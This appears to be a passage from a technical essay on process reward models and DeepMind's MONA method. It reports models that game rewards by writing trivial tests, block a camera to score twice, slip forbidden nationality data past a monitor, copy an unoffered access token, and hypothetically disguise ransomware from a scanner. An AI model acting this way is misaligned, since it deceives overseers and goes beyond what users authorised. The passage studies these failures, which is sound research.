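The soft label is far higher for the invalid step than for the valid one, and the hard label is the same for both. With a weaker completer, all eight continuations from the substitution might fail, and the valid step would then get a hard label of 0 and the invalid one a 1. Neither label matches advance endorsement either. A coach preparing students for a multiple-choice contest might recommend the symmetry argument as a quick guess, and a teacher of proofs would forbid it, but the argument would get the same labels in either setting.

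More continuations do not cure the hard label. If the completer has a chance $p$ of reaching the right answer from a false step, the step passes with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.1$, that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. The check on 160 steps fits this pattern. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell as the researchers added continuations, and they suspect this was because false steps were passing. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels with more continuations, but the researchers trained their PRM on hard labels because these were simpler to use, and saw no substantial difference in the PRM's performance.

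The labels also depended on the completer's training data. Wang and colleagues found that the labels became markedly worse when they removed the questions behind the 160 steps from that data, and they conclude that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance. This is reasonable engineering advice, but the correctness of a line of algebra can't depend on another model's training.

Wang and colleagues present an example of their PRM working well in which it gives a false step a high score. The problem, from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, is about an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. In the solution that the PRM chose, the second line gives the sum of the first six terms as $108 + 30d$ instead of $108 + 15d$, where $d$ is the difference between neighbouring terms. The PRM gave this line 0.85, and the solution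 still reached the right difference, −3. A solution that the ORM preferred gives the same sum as $90 + 15d$, which is also false, and ends with a wrong answer. The PRM gave that line 0.53. A labeller checking step correctness would reject both lines, but the PRM was trained on labels that mark a false step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it.

The labels worked well for picking right answers. On MATH, a PRM trained on them was better at choosing from up to 256 solutions than one trained on PRM800K. The researchers credit a dataset four times as large, and solutions that more closely resembled those of the models they were testing. They also used the PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning, which raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an ORM. All these figures count only final answers, so they don't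 show whether the reasoning was sound.

### Searching for the first error

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a method called OmegaPRM to find the first mistake with fewer continuations than testing every step. It starts with a solution that reached a wrong answer and runs continuations from the middle. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until one step remains. For a 16-step solution with eight continuations per test, this takes 4 × 8 = 32 continuations, compared with 128 for testing every step.

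OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree, so that another search can start from any of them. It prioritises continuations that went wrong from a position where most attempts succeed, since these contain mistakes the model should have avoided. OpenAI had used a similar principle to pick solutions for its labellers. Luo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected over 1.5 million labels without any human work. Combining the resulting PRM with voting raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%.

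The search finds the first point from which the completer no longer recovers, which may come well after the first false statement. Suppose a model is summing the whole numbers from 1 to 100, writes 50 × 101 = 5,500, and then gives 5,500 as its answer. If the completer corrects the product to 5,050 in one of eight continuations, the method marks the false multiplication as correct and the last line, which only repeats the result, as the first error. Luo and colleagues say they assume such cases do not occur. Better completers make this labeling error more common because they correct more mistakes. They also succeed more often from steps that are correct but hard, so a better completer may improve the labels overall, as Wang and colleagues found on grade-school problems.

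*MM-PRM* (2025) applied the same search to school mathematics with diagrams and got about 747,000 labels from 10,000 problems. According to the paper, a success estimate reflects the difficulty of the problem as well as the quality of the step, so a sound step in a visually complicated problem may score low. *MM-PRM* therefore trains on the fraction of successes, because a yes-or-no cut-off could label such a step incorrect.

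### A definition that depends on the answer

Researchers had been calling steps correct for years without a formal definition. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, noticed this and supplied one, based on two axioms:

1. If every step of a solution is correct, its final answer is right.
2. If any step of a solution is incorrect, its final answer is wrong.

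They conclude that a step is correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it, along with the steps before it. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a given solution, and let $\phi$ be 1 if the solution's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then step $t$ is correct if

$$\sum_{z_{t+1}, \dots, z_T} p(z_1, \dots, z_T)\, \phi(z_1, \dots, z_T) > 0,$$

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the solution. This is Math-Shepherd's hard label with an unlimited number of continuations.

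The second axiom does not hold for many real solutions. In the DeepMind trace about the baker, two mistakes cancel and the answer is right, so under the axiom both mistaken steps count as correct. The step "There are 2 days in a day" would also count as correct, because the solution containing it ended with the right number of masks. So would every false step that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics traces with right answers.

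Taken literally, the definition also counts almost every other step as correct. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to any text, so after any false step there is some chance that it writes "wait, that was wrong", starts again and gets the right answer. Every unfinished solution would therefore count as correct so far, and only a last line with the wrong answer could be incorrect. Process supervision would then amount to outcome supervision. In practice, this doesn't happen because developers exclude very unlikely words and limit the length of a solution, but whether a step counts as correct then depends on those settings.

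Feng and colleagues wanted the definition for a narrower purpose, to analyse how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. If the axioms hold, multiplying correctness labels shows whether the answer is right, whereas multiplying success estimates favours short solutions. Their experiments support treating the two kinds of label as different quantities, even though the definition ties both to the final answer. Multiplying worked badly for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and using only the last step's score worked best. For a PRM trained on PRM800K, multiplying worked well and the last step's score had no advantage.

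### Three sources of labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, trained a PRM on sampled labels and were disappointed with the results. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter PRM on sampled labels, one on the human labels in PRM800K, and one on labels from an AI judge, a model that read each step and decided whether it was correct. They tested each PRM in two ways. In the first test, the PRM chose the best of eight solutions, and a program checked the final answer. In the second, the PRM looked for the first error in solutions from ProcessBench, and it could score high only by both finding errors in faulty solutions and accepting sound ones.

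| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers, best of eight | Finding the first error (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labellers, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels had the fewest solutions to learn from and was the best at finding errors, but it came third at choosing answers, behind at least one of the two PRMs trained on sampled labels, which came first. The differences between PRMs are small in the column for choosing answers and large in the last column. None of the PRMs chose answers better than taking the most common of the eight, which was right 66.2% of the time.

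The fairest comparison is between the sampled labels and the AI judge's labels on the same 860,000 solutions. On the hardest, olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on sampled labels accepted 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. This fits the substitution example, because a completer often fails from a good step when the problem is hard. The PRM trained on sampled labels also found fewer of the errors, 12.1% against 22.3%. On grade-school problems, where a completer seldom fails from a good step, the sampled labels did better than both the AI judge's labels and the human labels.

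Zhang and colleagues also looked at the solutions in ProcessBench that have a right answer but a false step. Averaged over four sets of problems, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the false step 3.8% of the time, and the one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time. Missing these steps doesn't lower a PRM's score in the best-of-eight test, because the final answers are right. A PRM that rejects such a solution for its bad reasoning may even score lower. This explains how Wang and colleagues could find their labels better than PRM800K while Zhang and colleagues found them much worse.

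Some PRMs appear to have turned into answer checkers. Four publicly released ones, including one trained by Math-Shepherd's method, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer.

Zhang and colleagues propose using both automatic methods and keeping a solution only if they agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the solutions survived this filter, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the AI judge's labels. With a larger filtered dataset, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 at finding the first error and caught 53.9% of the false steps behind right answers. They also found that a step should count as incorrect only if all eight continuations fail, and that after filtering, these hard labels worked substantially better than fractions. They argue that a step is either correct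 or incorrect, so a fraction below 1 on a correct step misleads the PRM. *MM-PRM* preferred fractions, but it judged its PRMs by final answers, where an estimate of success is useful.

### Steps that a program can check

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so sampling cannot label its steps. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels them with Lean, a language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof as a series of English sentences and pairs each sentence with the Lean command that carries it out. The model gets no feedback from Lean while writing, because it would use that feedback to repair the mistakes the researchers want to label. Lean then runs the commands in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and all later ones count as incorrect. The dataset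 has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

Lean checks only whether each step is correct. It doesn't use an answer key, estimate anyone's chance of finishing, or assess whether a step is sensible. A model looking for the last digit of $2^{10000}$ could list the first 500 powers of 2, and Lean would accept every line, long after OpenAI's labellers would have stopped rating the list as Great. Lean also accepts a proof that works through 10,000 cases just as it accepts a short, illuminating one.

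Applying that standard to English sentences is harder, because a Lean command can fail even when the mathematics is sound. A second model reads the error message and decides whether the fault is in the mathematics or only in the formal syntax. If it is only in the syntax, the model may try to repair it once. To test the labels, the researchers gave 100 proofs to another model, Claude Opus 5, without showing it the labels. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect.

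Many of those disagreements came from four types of failure in the Lean code itself, such as rewriting an equation in the wrong direction. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was one of these types. The remaining labels still contain mistakes. In the two largest classes of error left, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound. The researchers attribute most of these 26 cases to correct steps whose Lean version failed. A "correct" label in this dataset is therefore much more trustworthy than an "incorrect" one.

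The labels are still useful. The researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to check proofs, one on LeanPRM and one on PRM800K, for the same number of updates. The LeanPRM copy did better on four of five tests, including one of proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where it scored 66.4 against 57.0. The PRM800K copy did better on ProcessBench, where the solutions are short and resemble those in PRM800K. PRM800K contains answers to competition questions while LeanPRM contains proofs, so these results don't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. The researchers also say they did not train on the same proofs with labels from an AI judge, so they can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the kind of text.

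Earlier projects used similar programs. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, FoVer labels steps with Z3, which tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, and Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. FoVer's training examples are formal, and its developers tested whether a PRM trained on them could also judge ordinary prose. Another project, Safe, translates each step of a finished solution into Lean to score the solution, but doesn't train a PRM.

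When the proof itself is written in Lean, there is no need to match sentences to commands. Suppose an AI proves a famous conjecture in 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a minute would need about 150 years of full-time work, but a computer can check every line.

Nobody would approve those lines one by one, in advance or afterwards, and the proof would be just as certain without that approval. People would still have to check that the formal statement at the top means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, since Lean would also verify a proof of the wrong statement. Beyond that, an overseer's approval would add little, because a line of Lean doesn't affect anything outside the proof, so a valid line that nobody would have chosen does no harm.

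### Judges who have seen the answer

AI judges can label steps written in ordinary language without formalizing them or running continuations. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write 35,000 solutions to 2,500 mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labeled each step 0 or 1, and the researchers trained a PRM on the roughly 33,000 solutions whose labels were in a usable form.

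The judge had access to the correct final answer. Its instructions were to assess whether each step was correct, necessary and logically consistent, and then to compare the solution's answer with the correct one. If the answers matched, the solution passed this stage. If they differed, the judge had to recheck its verdicts, because some steps might be wrong. The judge therefore rechecked a false step only if the solution's final answer was wrong.

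Suppose the judge misses 20% of false steps on the first reading, and a second reading of solutions with wrong answers catches half of those it missed. It would miss 10% of the false steps in solutions with wrong answers and 20% of those in solutions with right answers. The labels would be less reliable for false steps in solutions with right answers, which an outcome check also misses and where independent step labels would be most valuable. A second reading can also lead the judge to reject sound steps, because it has been told that something is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found effects in both directions when they gave AI judges false information about the answer.

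The instructions defined a "necessary" step as one that "indeed helps to solve this problem". This resembles how OpenAI's labellers separated Great from Okay, but the judge applies the criterion in hindsight. OpenAI's rules allowed a Great rating for "Try 8 for the daughter's age", but a judge with access to the daughter's actual age, 10, could easily decide that trying 8 did not help. The judge also gives a single label for three criteria, so a 0 may mean that a step is false, unnecessary or inconsistent with the rest.

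Zheng and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators on 2,100 solutions to a separate set of 150 problems. The correlation with the annotators' scores was 0.64 for the judge and 0.60 for the PRM trained on its labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. These correlations are moderate, and they reflect more than agreement about steps. The annotators awarded up to seven points for covering the steps of a reference solution and three for a right final answer, then deducted points for repetition, early errors and lack of rigour. Since the judge also knew the right answer, some of the agreement may come from the judge and the annotators both favouring solutions that reached it.

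Hiding the answer would remove this bias, but not the judge's other mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four leading commercial models to label the steps of 200 proofs, which have no answer to reveal. The models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. In one round, all four mislabelled the same 26 proofs. Lean may have mislabelled some of these proofs instead, but the models may also tend to make the same mistakes, in which case a second AI judge would be a poor check on the first.

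### Agents that write software

For agents, researchers usually go back to judging steps by their results. A step in mathematics is true or false whatever happens next, but it is less obvious what it would mean for opening a file or running a search to be correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes the usual view that an agent's action has no clear-cut correctness and that developers must estimate its merit from eventual outcomes.

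*AgentPRM* (2025) follows this approach, scoring each decision by its long-term promise and its immediate progress. To save computation, it adjusts the estimate for one step using the estimate for the next, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, instead of running many continuations to the end as Math-Shepherd does. In tests on three agent tasks with a small model, the resulting PRM was more than eight times as compute-efficient as the alternatives.

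Such a score would reward GPT-5.6 Sol's copying of an access token. Suppose the stalled job had a 10% chance of finishing before the agent copied the token and a 90% chance afterwards. If promise is the chance of success after an action and progress is the increase in that chance, the copying scores 0.9 for promise and 0.8 for progress. It might be the highest-scoring action in the session. Asking the user for permission would score lower, because the job would still be waiting.

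In software engineering, the result is usually whether the agent's changes pass a set of tests. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) argues that a task may take tens or hundreds of steps, and that a single pass or fail at the end gives little information about which steps helped. It adds a PRM that scores the steps against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric could convey advance endorsement of methods, since one of its criteria might forbid using credentials that the user never offered. But *SWE-TRACE* aims to find the decisions that contributed to success, and a rubric written only for that purpose would not need such a criterion.

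*AgentLens* (2026) reports that four well-known collections of agents' work, SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and the OpenHands logs, also select or organise their records mainly by outcome. To expose "lucky passes", in which an agent's work passes the tests despite a poor process, it compares each run with a reference built from several passing runs. This can reveal detours and wasted effort. But if most of the passing runs took the same improper shortcut, the reference would include it, and a run that avoided the shortcut would appear to deviate from the reference.

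Bhat proposes checking steps without looking at results, by requiring each step to satisfy a contract, which is a set of conditions that a program can test. For instance, a tool call must have the form the tool expects, and any names in it must appear in the source material. These checks give agents something like Lean's labels, although Bhat says that many of them only catch certain violations and do not prove that a step is right. A command that copies a credential token can satisfy a contract about form, because it names a real file and a real destination. To block it, somebody would have to decide beforehand that agents may not move credentials, and write that rule into the contract.

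Researchers could still use records of past work to collect advance endorsement. They could cut a run just before an important action, hide everything that followed, and ask a reviewer whether the agent should go ahead. The reviewer would need to know what the user had authorised, which a log of commands and test results may not show. This would be worth doing even for runs that passed every test, because approving actions only after seeing their results can bring back reward hacking.

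## DeepMind's 2025 coding experiment with correct but inadequate tests

A model that writes a program and also the tests for that program can earn full marks by making the tests easy. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this weakness to compare two ways of training on the same step scores. The scores rewarded tests for being correct, but not for checking anything difficult. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct, trivial tests and bad programs. When the researchers stopped crediting the test-writing step with the program's reward, the model wrote better programs.

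The method is MONA, short for Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It follows Karnofsky's rule about credit, so training counts only an action's immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximises the current reward plus everything expected later. If $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r(s_i,a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ there, and $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$ the rewards at later steps up to the last one, $T$, the policy $\pi$ should choose

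$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]\Big).$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and puts a forecast in their place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

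The model still carries out whole tasks during training. The developers then split the record of each attempt into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward if it isn't already there, and update the model as if each step were a complete task. The model can still learn to follow long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward that depends on at least two of its steps, none of which is enough alone. Writing easy tests and a bad program fits this definition. The easy tests earn nothing extra by themselves, and the bad program would fail proper tests, but together they earn full reward. MONA is meant for hacks that nobody notices, which developers can't fix in the usual way by changing the reward.

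The method also has a theoretical result in its favour, which bears on Byrnes's worry that an AI trained this way couldn't do anything significant. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over immediately afterwards. The model then picks, at every step, the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the total reward the expert can expect from situation $s$, a standard theorem gives

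$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ \ge\ V_{\pi}(s).$$

So the model does at least as well as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator would only equal her. If the expert's policy is the best possible, so is the model's. The researchers call this an "existence proof". The result requires an accurate forecast for every action the model might propose. Byrnes's overseer has no such forecast and can't tell the useful question about bolts from a thousand similar ones.

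### What each agent has an incentive to control

Theorem 3.1 of the paper compares the incentives that the two objectives create, using a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. This is true exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action.

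For ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path runs from an action $a_i$ to every later reward:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

In the diagram, $s_i$ is the state that the action produces, not the one in which the agent chose it. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. For MONA there are only two such paths, which run from the action through the state it produces to either the immediate reward or the overseer's approval. The action still affects what happens later, but no later reward counts towards it. The agent therefore has an incentive to control only the state it produces immediately, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

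In the coding task, the model writes the tests first. Ordinary training gives it an incentive to control how easily its program will pass them. With MONA, it has an incentive to control only the tests and their immediate score.

MONA still rewards the agent for the overseer's approval, so the agent has a reason to make a proposal look better than it is, as Byrnes expected of Karnofsky's procedure. The theorem also assumes that nothing from later states affects the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the program does before she rates the tests, the agent again has an incentive to influence later results. Finally, the theorem covers each action separately, but a single network chooses all of them, and a proof about incentives can't rule out that what the network learns at one step changes how it behaves at another.

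### Ten tests and a program

The researchers started from Mostly Basic Python Problems, a public collection of short programming exercises. Many of its tests were wrong, and some of its questions were too vague for expert programmers to interpret. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to help rewrite the problems and to generate new ones. To remove ambiguous problems, they generated 20 solutions to each and kept only the problems on which most solutions behaved alike. This left 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reference tests.

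The experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first step, the model read a problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In the second step, it saw the problem and its own tests and wrote the program. The reward did not use the reference tests and had the following components.

| Step | Component | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Validity and correctness, averaged over the tests | 0 to 1 |
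| Tests | Number of tests | 1, less 0.1 for each test above or below ten |
| Tests | No usable block of tests | −0.1 |
| Program | Share of the model's own tests passed | 0 to 1 |
| Program | Length | −0.002 per character |
| Program | Failure of the testing environment | −1 (almost never happened) |

The total for the tests counted for only a tenth as much as the total for the program.

A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did not change during training, rated the tests. A test got 1 point if its input was allowed and its expected output was right, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The average measures step correctness, although the rater's instructions describe it as "the overall quality and effectiveness of the provided test suite". The criteria don't include whether the tests cover the problem, so ten copies of one correct test get the maximum score.

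Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left coverage out to model an overseer who can check only part of an AI's work and depends on the AI for the rest of the evaluation. This might happen in complicated projects where no reference tests exist.

In both steps, the researchers told the model "You are a bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution. They needed it to start badly so that they could see it learn, because Google had already trained Gemini so heavily on similar problems that more training would not have improved its programs. They believe the prompt affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. It does not seem to have caused the reward hacking, since they report that without it, ordinary training produced the same hack and MONA did not improve the model. The comparison between the two methods is fair because both used this prompt, but both models were recovering an ability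 they had been told to suppress.

### From narrow tests to constant answers

The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using different random seeds, for about 1,500 steps. At first its tests were mostly correct but rather narrow, and its programs had obvious faults. For example, one program that was supposed to return the smaller of two numbers returned the larger.

After 300 to 400 training steps, the programs had improved under both methods, but the tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinarily trained model tested it on nine single words and an empty string. The MONA model's tests included single letters, a space and phrases of several words. Both sets contained mistakes (one gave "Pandas" instead of "PandaS"), so the rater had little reason to prefer either. But a program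 that capitalised only the first and last letters of the whole string could pass every correct test in the ordinarily trained model's set.

By about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was clearly hacking its reward. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and output, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's built-in sorting function, which is hardly more difficult. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's strange choice to the length penalty, since leaving out the call to the sorting function saves eight characters, worth 0.016 of reward. Later, the ordinarily trained model settled on a strategy that works for almost any problem. It repeated a single test ten times and wrote a program that always returned the answer to that test.

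Ordinary training therefore earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the reference tests, while MONA's did much better. MONA's lower reward was expected, because MONA does not try to maximise the total. During training, both models tried combinations of easy tests and bad programs, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, on loan applications, in which the ordinarily trained model got forbidden information about applicants past a monitor.

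### Where the protection came from

Under the reward rules, the step scores played only a small part. One problem asked for a program that removes repeated neighbours from a list, so that 1, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2. The ordinarily trained model repeatedly used an empty list to test its program, which was about 35 characters long and always returned an empty list. Suppose an honest attempt has ten varied tests, one with a wrong expected output, and a 150-character program that passes the other nine. Without discounting, training credits the two sets of tests as follows.

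| Tests | Step score | Program's reward | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list, ten times | 0.200 | 0.930 | 1.130 | 0.200 |
| Varied, one wrong | 0.193 | 0.600 | 0.793 | 0.193 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests by a wide margin, because they are rewarded for the program they make possible. Giving the step score more weight would not prevent this, since the trivial tests already have the highest score available. In the paper's terms, rewarding steps while still crediting them for later rewards encourages a process that looks good and also brings a high final reward. Accurate correctness labels, such as those from a perfect PRM, would have had the same problem here.

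A better label might have caught this hack, since nobody asked in advance would have called ten copies of an empty-list test a sensible way to check a program. But later reward can outweigh an overseer's disapproval, as it did in the lidar example, where the AI posed as a customer. Ordinary training would also keep pushing the AI towards weaknesses in the tests that the overseer did not recognise.

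Under MONA, a correctness score was enough, because the protection in this experiment came from cutting the tests off from the program's reward and did not need rich endorsement. The rater gave the score before the program existed, as advance endorsement requires, but no one asked the rater whether these were good tests to write or how useful they would be. Farquhar and colleagues count the score as a form of foresight approval because correct tests help only indirectly to produce a correct program. That description is generous, since neither of the rubric's two criteria concerns the future.

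This may not hold elsewhere, because MONA doesn't give more credit for varied tests. In the table, trivial tests earn 0.007 more, and the two kinds would earn the same if the varied tests were all correct. Gemini presumably wrote varied tests because it had learned to in earlier training, and MONA did little to discourage this. A model without that habit, or the same model after much longer training, might shift towards trivial tests because they are easier to get right. Rewarding coverage would then matter. Advance endorsement supplies this kind of judgement, which a correctness score leaves out.

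### Noisy approval in a gridworld

The coding task has only two steps. For longer sequences, the researchers used a simulated world called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves per episode. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and get almost twice the reward.

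To simulate an overseer, the researchers worked out the best policy for the task as they intended it, with a penalty of 1 for the second box. They set the approval for each move to the future reward this policy could expect after it. They simulated worse overseers by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9. They also varied the horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action, from one (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning).

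With perfect approval and a horizon of one, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. Blocking became more likely as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent with a horizon of one did the job less reliably, because a move towards the hole raises the perfect forecast by only about 0.01, which even mild noise can hide. Looking further ahead helped because the agent could then take account of the reward for the box itself. Even with heavy noise, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent usually pushed in one box and did not hack.

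The researchers could find a safe horizon because they knew what the hack was and could count how often it happened. When they changed the environment so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. Developers who don't know what hack to expect can't tell how many steps it would take, and the researchers say these developers would have to guess conservatively. Random noise is also a lenient model of human error, because a real overseer may make the same mistake every time, which the agent can learn to exploit.

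The results from removing approval altogether support the lesson from the coding task. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but it avoided reward hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. The short horizon made the agent safe, and approval was mainly needed to make it competent.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a neural network, since the first version calculated the best action for every position. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates, extracted from DeepMind's released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no reward hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. DeepMind's researchers also started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned this behaviour in about as many training steps as it had needed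 to learn the task from scratch. MONA must therefore do more than steer the agent away from discovering the hack.

The approval in these runs came from a perfect policy, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with simple statistical models trained on sample episodes. One predicted whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. His best run had no reward hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to hack it. The runs also had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's, and he ran most settings only once. Heath asks whether MONA kept the agent safe or the approval was too weak to teach it anything.

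### Hacks within one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the coding task, the model could write good tests and then a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected output, without solving the problem. The hack happens entirely in the second step, so MONA would reward it. In this experiment, a length penalty discouraged it. Ten cases of 40 characters each would incur a penalty of 0.8, most of the reward for passing every test. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is also hacking its reward in single steps, since each flattering reply gets immediate approval.

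Developers decide what counts as a single step. If the model had written the tests and the program in one reply, with one reward at the end, the hack in this experiment would have been a single-step hack and MONA would have reinforced it. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and small enough, with a safety margin, that an AI could not do unacceptable harm in one step. They say this could be a strong constraint for a very capable AI. They also argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, which is plausible for a short program but less so for a reply that contains hours of work.

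### No guarantee, and a cost

MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model may still carry them out. It may have picked up aims that its reward doesn't encourage, which was Byrnes's main worry about Karnofsky's audits. It may also stumble into a hack because the first step happens to score well by itself. For example, trivial tests get full marks for correctness. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, and think an AI is highly unlikely to find a serious long-term hack without planning for it.

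The researchers also could not prove some claims that seem obvious, such as that looking further ahead always earns more reward. They give a small counterexample in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the most possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A shorter horizon therefore doesn't guarantee less reward hacking, although they expect it to help in practice.

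Like Karnofsky's audits, MONA has a drawback, since a model is unlikely to learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's move 37. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a surprising strategy with a high reward could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is most valuable here.

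In 2025 the DeepMind researchers did not recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct. They advised more monitoring first, but warned against relying on a monitor as a training signal. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can email ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training penalises the agent for being caught, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers expect that the agent would not learn this under MONA, because compressing the code would not look more useful to the overseer. That is right if the overseer alone decides the reward for sending the email. But if that reward also includes the scanner's penalty, compressing the code avoids the penalty immediately, so the agent would learn to do it under MONA too.

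## Judging a step before or after its result is known

MONA requires that an overseer's approval of an action not depend on the action's result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this requirement by violating it in a loan experiment. The AI did not use a forbidden piece of information in its decisions when the approval came from a rater who saw no result, but it did when the approval came from letting the work continue and scoring the final result.

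### A forbidden clue in loan applications

The AI in this experiment handles applications for a $5,000 loan in two steps. It first summarises the relevant facts from an application, which lists the applicant's age, income, expenses, job, education, gender and nationality. It then accepts or rejects the applicant using only its summary. Nationality must not affect the summary or the decision, so a model that training doesn't change reads each summary and deducts up to 1 point for mentioning or hinting at nationality. The decision earns +1 if it matches the answer in the data and −1 otherwise.

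The researchers built the data so that breaking the rule would pay. They marked applicants whose income exceeded their expenses "accept" and the rest "reject", then reversed 30% of these answers at random. Finally, they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. Cash flow therefore agrees with the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. An agent that is right with probability $p$ can expect a reward of

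$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is 0.4 if it relies on cash flow and 1 if it relies on nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's score rose above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the rewarded answer the same. The ordinarily trained agent then did far worse, but the change did not affect the agent trained with MONA, which had already reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

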